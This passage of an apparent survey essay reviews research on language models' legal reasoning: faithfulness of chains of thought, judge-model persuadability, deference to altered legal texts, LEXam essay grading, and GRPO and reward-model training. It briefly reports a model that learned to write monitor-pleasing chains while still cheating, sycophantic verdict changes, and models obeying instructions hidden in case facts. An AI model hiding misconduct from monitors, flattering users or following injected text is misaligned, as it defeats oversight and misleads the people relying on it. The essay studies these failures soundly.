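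The best counterargument is that some tasks are too hard to do without intermediate results, so the model must be relying partly on the chain to reach its answer. Tax calculation is probably one of these tasks, since GPT-5.2 did very badly at it without written steps. CaseHOLD probably isn't, because a decision model can do well on it without writing anything. A chain about a choice of holding could therefore have no effect on the answer, even if every sentence in it is true. This suggests judging faithfulness task by task. A chain can also be useful without being complete, since a supervisor who reads it for signs of misconduct benefits even if only some of the misconduct shows up.

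Training pressure on the chain of thought could remove those signs. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which developers rewarded a model for chains that looked harmless to a monitor, and the model learned to write such chains while still cheating.

Human judges do not always give faithful reasons either. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a GPT model an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American judges and a group of law students. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and how strongly the precedent favoured the defendant. Sympathy influenced the judges, whereas the model mostly followed the precedent. Yet none of the groups' written reasons mentioned sympathy, and three judges reversed the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a different case in which sympathy influenced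 neither the judges nor GPT, so the first result may not hold for judging in general.

Barez and colleagues still want a higher standard for models. People can cross-examine a human expert and check documents, but users often accept a model's chain of thought without checking it. Training can lead a model to conceal things in a way that has no close human parallel. Researchers are also allowed to inspect a model's internal activity, but not a judge's.

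Sound reasons are useful to a litigant even if they are unfaithful, because a lawyer can check them against the statute and the file. But they cannot rule out that something improper decided the case. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors with assigned backgrounds and were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was opposite to the juror's. The models were imitating people with particular views, so this does not show how they would decide as neutral judges. It does show a kind of influence that could go unnoticed in a single case, because each verdict could come with a plausible rationale, and that only a comparison across many cases would reveal.

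### When the better advocate wins

A judge should listen to arguments, but the result should not depend too much on who makes them. Suttle and Lillis tested language models against this standard using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in every case, so there is no agreed correct answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. Because the advocates were assigned sides at random, each would win about half the time before a judge who ignored the quality of the arguments.

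The researchers also repeated some trials with the order of the parties reversed. In a separate test, the judge model decided the case from the facts alone and then read an argument for the other side, with or without first being reminded of its decision. The table gives percentages.

| Judge | Wins by the stronger advocate, most uneven pairing | Verdict changed when order reversed | Changed after one-sided argument | Same, with own decision shown |
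|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 67 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 73 | 18 | 11 | 55 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 82 | 26 | 93 | 69 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, non-reasoning | 90 | 16 | 76 | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 58 | 82 | 77 |

*Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last three columns.

The better advocate won nine times in ten when DeepSeek 3.1 was the judge. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order of the parties changed, so although it looks the least open to influence in the first column, it probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones and decided almost at random.

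A model run twice will sometimes change its verdict by chance. With no arguments in the prompt, Gemini gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs would differ in roughly 8% to 15% of trials. The 11% in the table is therefore no evidence that order affected its verdicts. Claude gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so its 18% is well above chance. Claude also changed its verdict far more often when the prompt showed its first decision followed by a user arguing against it, which suggests that the changes came more from a tendency to please the user than from the argument itself.

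More reasoning did not reliably make the judge models harder to persuade. At higher reasoning settings, the large commercial models were slightly harder to persuade in five of six comparisons, but several other models were easier to persuade, and only one difference was statistically significant. Occasionally a judge model named a winner that contradicted its own reasoning, as also happened with the three human judges.

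A judge model makes no mistake in being persuaded by an argument if that argument is better. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1's highest, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o's lowest, though the judge models consistently found them the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, barely more than chance, so their ratings are an unreliable standard.

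### Deference to authority

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how models respond to misleading legal texts. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU law affects another, for example by repealing it. Guessing would score 25%. The models answered from memory, then with the real texts, and then with texts in which the researchers had altered details such as dates, scope or exceptions. The prompt allowed the models to disregard a text that seemed misleading.

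| Model | From memory | Real texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Most models scored well below chance with the altered texts, so the texts led them to particular wrong answers. The models that gained the most accuracy from the real texts also tended to lose the most from the altered ones. Molfetta and colleagues argue that law is more vulnerable than medicine, where GPT-OSS 120B still scored 54.8% with altered texts. But four of the seven models they tested did worse on the altered medical questions than on the altered legal ones, so the contrast depends on the model.

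How far the models were at fault is also debatable. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in the tax statute, a model had to apply the new numbers to be right, and *Cited but Not Consulted* treats a verdict as suspect if it stays the same after the authority changes. Molfetta and colleagues, by contrast, penalise models for following a changed text. A lawyer who receives an unfamiliar version of a regulation would look up the official one, but these models could not.

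Deference is harder to defend when the text has no authority. *Cited but Not Consulted* hid instructions in the facts of a case, and five models followed them 73% to 96% of the time, more often than they changed their verdicts when the law changed. A fairer test of how models judge sources would mix genuine and forged amendments, give the model access to the official register, and score it on both applying the genuine ones and rejecting the forged ones.

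## Law exam essays: models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models were far better than ordinary ones at calculating tax, and the best of them make very few mistakes on the LSAT. A program can check the answers on both tests, as it can for many of the problems that developers use to train these models. A program cannot check a law exam essay in this way, so essays are a good test of whether the reasoning models learn in training carries over to law, but they are hard to train on directly.

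### Training on answers that a program can check

Several of the legal models in this section were trained with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes it, the current model writes a group of answers to each question. A program then scores every answer and compares it with the rest of its group:

> advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

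Suppose a model writes four chains of thought for the cafeteria problem, and only one ends in the right answer, 9. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct chain has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Training adjusts the parameters to make every token in the correct chain slightly more probable and the tokens in the others slightly less probable. The process repeats with more problems. If all four chains are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

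Nobody has to write a worked solution, because the program needs only the final answer. But it rewards every step before a right answer, including bad steps. This is a bigger risk with yes-or-no legal questions than with arithmetic. For example, GPT-3.5's backwards reasoning about Sophia and Ava would have earned the full reward because its conclusion was right.

### What an essay is marked on

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. In one question, A and B live in Switzerland and C lives in France. Under their contract, disputes are to be resolved by "arbitration in Switzerland or by French courts". B wants to start arbitration against A, and the student has to say whether a Swiss statute, the PILA, governs the clause's validity.

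In the model answer, the professor first considers whether "Switzerland" is specific enough to count as the seat of the arbitration, which is doubtful. The next question is whether at least one party lives abroad. Lawyers disagreed about whether "party" here means a party to the contract or to the proceedings. The professor follows the Swiss supreme court, which looked at the parties to the proceedings. Since A and B both live in Switzerland, the PILA does not apply.

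A program could check for the final "no", but a student who guessed would be right half the time. Most of the student's work is finding the two issues and recognising the disagreement. Some of the exams' answer keys mark a point "(-/+)", meaning a student may argue either way if the argument is legally sound. To reward such an answer, a grader must be able to recognise a sound argument it has not seen before.

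One language model answered that the PILA did apply, relying on the wrong article. It discussed which law governs the validity of the clause, a related but different question. A grading model gave the answer 0.2 out of 1. Fan and colleagues often found this kind of misreading, along with citations of laws and court decisions that do not exist.

### How LEXam grades essays

LEXam has 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions in German or English. They come from 116 courses, and most concern Swiss law. For open questions, LEXam prompts models to write a structured, exam-style analysis with exact citations. For multiple-choice questions, it prompts them to reason step by step through the facts, issue, rule, application and conclusion. LEXam has no direct-answering condition, so it compares kinds of model but does not measure the effect of the reasoning instruction.

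GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each score every open answer by comparing it with the professor's answer, and the lowest of the three scores counts. Using the lowest score offsets overly high scores from models such as GPT-4o, which scored answers 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale than human experts did.

To validate this panel, three legal experts scored the same 50 answers. Fan and colleagues then checked whether the panel's score or one expert's score was closer to the average of the other two experts. The panel was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert. But an expert's score was easy to beat, because the experts differed from one another by about two points out of ten. A grader that gave every answer 3 out of 10 would have been closer than an expert about half the time.

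The correlations are better evidence. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.76 on the German answers and 0.92 on the English ones, though there were only 13 English answers. The sample also included answers from deliberately weak models, which are easy to tell from good ones, so the correlations are weaker evidence of whether the panel can rank two strong models. GPT-4o alone ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5, while the panel ranks GPT-5 first.

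### Reasoning models and ordinary models

These are the panel's average scores out of 100 for some of the 35 models:

| Model | Type | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 67.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | reasoning | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | ordinary | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | reasoning | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ordinary | 56.0 |
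| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | reasoning | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 52.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | reasoning | 27.3 |

Reasoning models got all the highest scores, but they are also newer and stronger in other ways. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 are a fairer comparison, and their scores differ by only half a point, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, by 3.4 points, a far smaller lead than it had on the tax amounts. Trained reasoning evidently helps much less on essays scored by these graders.

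Some reasoning models may have scored too low because of a token limit. Fan and colleagues limited them to 8,192 tokens, including the reasoning, so a model could run out before finishing its answer. GPT-5 nano's scores vary much more from question to question than those of an ordinary model with the same average, as one would expect if some of its answers were missing or cut short.

The newest scores are for multiple-choice questions with 16 options, so random guessing would get about 6% right. GPT-5.2 got 52.5% right and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 52.4%. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest among the listed models not trained to reason at length, with 26.1%, but it is much older than the other two, so the gap is weak evidence that such training helps.

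An experiment with 385 other questions is more informative. Each question has five statements, and each answer option is a different combination of them. Fan and colleagues changed only the number of options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5 | 44.1 | 36.9 | 24.9 |
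| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 |

R1 had no advantage over V3 with four options but led by 8 or 9 points with more options. A model can often find the right answer among four options by judging a few of the five statements correctly, but 32 options cover every combination, so it has to judge all five correctly. Trained reasoning may therefore help most when a partly correct analysis is not enough to identify the answer.

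The falling scores are about what one would expect from a model that makes ordinary mistakes, though Fan and colleagues see them as a sign that models guess and rely on superficial cues. If a model judged each statement correctly 81% of the time, made its errors independently, and picked the option closest to its judgments, it would score about 71%, 56%, 43% and 35% on the four versions, each within 5 points of Gemini's result.

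On 30 four-option questions about Swiss law, a bachelor's student got 60% right and a jurist with doctoral training got 80%. These scores are only a rough guide to human performance because they come from one person at each level.

### Six essays from Taiwan

Yu, Huang and Shao (2025), in *Unpacking Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested step-by-step prompting on six essay questions about Taiwanese family and inheritance law. They split these into 68 sub-questions, mostly calculations and yes-or-no questions. An answer with the right result still counted as wrong if it confused the people's roles or their order of inheritance. The table gives accuracy on the sub-questions and the average score for the full essays, which a law professor and a law student marked out of 10.

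| Model | Sub-questions, baseline | Sub-questions, with steps | Essay, baseline | Essay, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 84.2% | 86.6% | 6.50 | 9.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.3% | 94.5% | 6.12 | 8.04 |
| Copilot | 82.2% | 86.4% | 5.83 | 7.42 |
| Grok 3 | 84.3% | 89.5% | 6.25 | 8.08 |

All four models improved on the sub-questions, and the gains for Gemini (p = 0.013) and Grok (p = 0.031) were statistically significant. These p-values match a test on six pairs of averages, one pair per essay. Neither gain remains significant under the simplest correction for multiple comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0125 when four models are tested.

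In the guided condition, the model answered one sub-question at a time, and a person confirmed or corrected each answer before the next. The model then wrote its essay from the checked answers, so the essay scores do not measure ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. In a second report on the experiment, *Structured Evaluation of Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, Yu, Huang and Shao call this method "Guided Question Answering with Feedback" and distinguish it from chain-of-thought prompting. They also credit the method for the gains on the sub-questions, so a person's corrections may have contributed to those gains too.

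The reports have other problems. The average scores by model and by question should agree, since they summarise the same essays, but the averages by model are about 1.3 points higher. Both sets of averages show an average gain of 2 points. The second report also gives results for GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are not among the four models listed as tested.

One of the essays shows what the guidance did and didn't fix. A wants to divorce B, so he falsely tells her that his parents have agreed to act as witnesses and forges their signatures. He then marries E and has a daughter, F, with her. After A dies, E registers his land in her own name and F's, and B demands that the registration be cancelled.

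Taiwanese law requires real witnesses for such a divorce, so A and B were still married. A's marriage to E was therefore void, and E does not inherit. F inherits because the law treats A as having acknowledged her as his child. B can have E's registration cancelled but not F's.

Gemini's first answer treated the forgery as a fraud that affected B's consent, assumed that the divorce was valid, and went wrong on every later issue. It repeated Maria's mistake by matching the forged signatures, which bear on the requirement of witnesses, to a rule about consent. The guided answer identified the missing witnesses and the void second marriage. But even though a person had checked the intermediate answers, it failed to cite the article on cancelling the registration, and it stated that any parent–child relationship is enough to inherit, without explaining how F acquired her legal status.

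### Rewards for legal reasoning

Researchers have also tried to train legal reasoning directly. The simplest way is to use legal problems with numerical answers. *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) describes LexPam, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on legal calculations in two stages of reinforcement learning. It averaged 60.7% on a set of such problems, compared with 18.8% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size. Misreading a provision usually changes the result, so the final amount is a fairly good check on the legal reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but most legal questions don't have a numerical answer.

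SyLeR, the system in *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), retrieves statutes and precedents. It is trained first on examples written as legal syllogisms, then with reinforcement learning that rewards keeping to that structure. In *PoliLegalLM*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that this reward depends on similarity and does too little to penalise answers that sound plausible but are legally wrong. The false analysis of Maria's claim illustrates the problem, because it states true facts, draws a conclusion from them, and differs from a correct analysis by only a few words.

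*Unilaw-R1* (2025) trains a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 wrote and another model filtered. It then trains the model with GRPO, using rewards for format, accuracy and legal effect. Huang, Hu and colleagues warn that such rewards can pass on the blind spots of whatever judges the answers. The filtering carries a similar risk, because if a chain misreads a statute and the filtering model misreads it the same way, the chain will stay in the training data.

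The researchers trained their own model, PoliLegalLM, without scoring chains of thought. After earlier training on legal texts and tasks, the model answers a batch of questions, and the researchers keep those it answers badly. For each question, they label the expert's reference answer as preferred and the model's answer as rejected. Training then widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, relative to the previous version of the model. This gap can widen even while both answers become less probable, so the researchers add a second term that directly raises the probability of the reference answer.

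This method assumes that the reference answer is always better, which is usually true for questions with one right answer. But on an essay point marked "(-/+)", the model may have argued soundly for the other side. If the automatic metric gives that answer a low score, training will make the model less likely to produce it.

The results also give little sign that this last stage improved reasoning. The average score rose from 59.5 to 62.2 on LexEval, a Chinese legal benchmark, but hardly moved on another, LawBench (60.94 to 60.95). Within LexEval, the score for ethics rose by 13.5 points and memorisation by 5.6, while logical inference rose by only 1.0. Part of the gain in ethics reversed a drop caused by the supervised training.

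### Can a model supply the reward?

If no program can check an essay, another language model could grade it during training. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this with 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. A model has to pick the response that a scoring guide and a human annotator both preferred, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy for five models. In the last column, the model also received a reference answer.

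| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3 | 83.0 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0 | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 75.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1 | 74.9 | – |

Thinking changed accuracy by −0.9 to +1.7 points. The researchers conclude that it usually helps, but with 1,331 pairs these changes could be due to chance. Reference answers made a much bigger difference, adding 5 points for Claude and 8 for Qwen3-14B. They helped less with drafting legal documents, where two responses can both be good without resembling the reference. On the 124 drafting pairs, the reference raised Claude's accuracy from 82.7% to 85.5% but lowered GPT-4o's from 68.6% to 65.3%. With so few pairs, these changes are uncertain too.

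Training Qwen3-8B as a specialised grader was less effective than giving it a reference answer. The best version trained on 39,000 pairs scored 79.0%, while the untrained model with a reference answer scored 82.3%. Asking models to write their own marking criteria first did not reliably help, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy from 80.7% to 71.8%.

The 87% accuracy is higher than the rate at which human annotators agreed with one another in a small check (about 80%), but the researchers had first removed pairs with close scores and pairs where the annotator disagreed with the automatic scoring. In training, the grader would have to compare several answers from the same model, which are probably more alike. Its mistakes would also matter more than in a one-off test. For example, if a grader tends to favor answers with more citations, training will produce more citations, whether or not they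 are correct.

The researchers tested one practical use of graders. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 100 questions, 50 from each of two benchmarks, and a grader chose the best. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader, the average score rose from 51.0 to 54.3. With the weakest grader tested, it was 50.9. A good grader can therefore find better answers among those a model already writes, but the experiment does not show that training a model against the grader would be safe.

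### Trials with people

These tests all score the text a model produces, but in practice somebody reads that text, checks it and decides what to use. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) studied this in a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with the reasoning model o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources), or without AI.

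Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity significantly on five of the six tasks, by about 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. The effects were especially strong for complex tasks such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analyses, but their work also contained some invented material. Students who used Vincent AI produced about as much invented material as students without AI.

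A benchmark can measure how many false citations a model produces, but not how many a student will catch before handing in the work, or whether checking takes more time than the model saves. Random assignment matters because students who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. The trial does not isolate the effect of trained reasoning because no group used an ordinary model without retrieval, so the deeper analysis could have come from other strengths of o1-preview. The results may also not hold for newer models.

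Law students also know which facts to give a model, but many people with legal problems do not. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that benchmarks such as LEXam hide this difficulty because a lawyer has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. About three quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. In a study that Lou and Shin cite, people without legal training who filed claims through a mock online court reported the legally relevant details less effectively than lawyers did.

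When Lou and Shin rewrote some of LEXam's multiple-choice questions to resemble such accounts, all three models they tested became less accurate. More training in reasoning may not solve this, since Lou and Shin also cite a study in which such training made models 24% less likely, on average, to decline to answer when they should.

Maria, for instance, might write only that her landlord "had my new address", without mentioning that she gave it to him by telephone. A model could reason correctly from her account and still wrongly tell her that she is owed double the deposit. A trial with real tenants would show how often the model asks about such details, and whether tenants realise that they matter.
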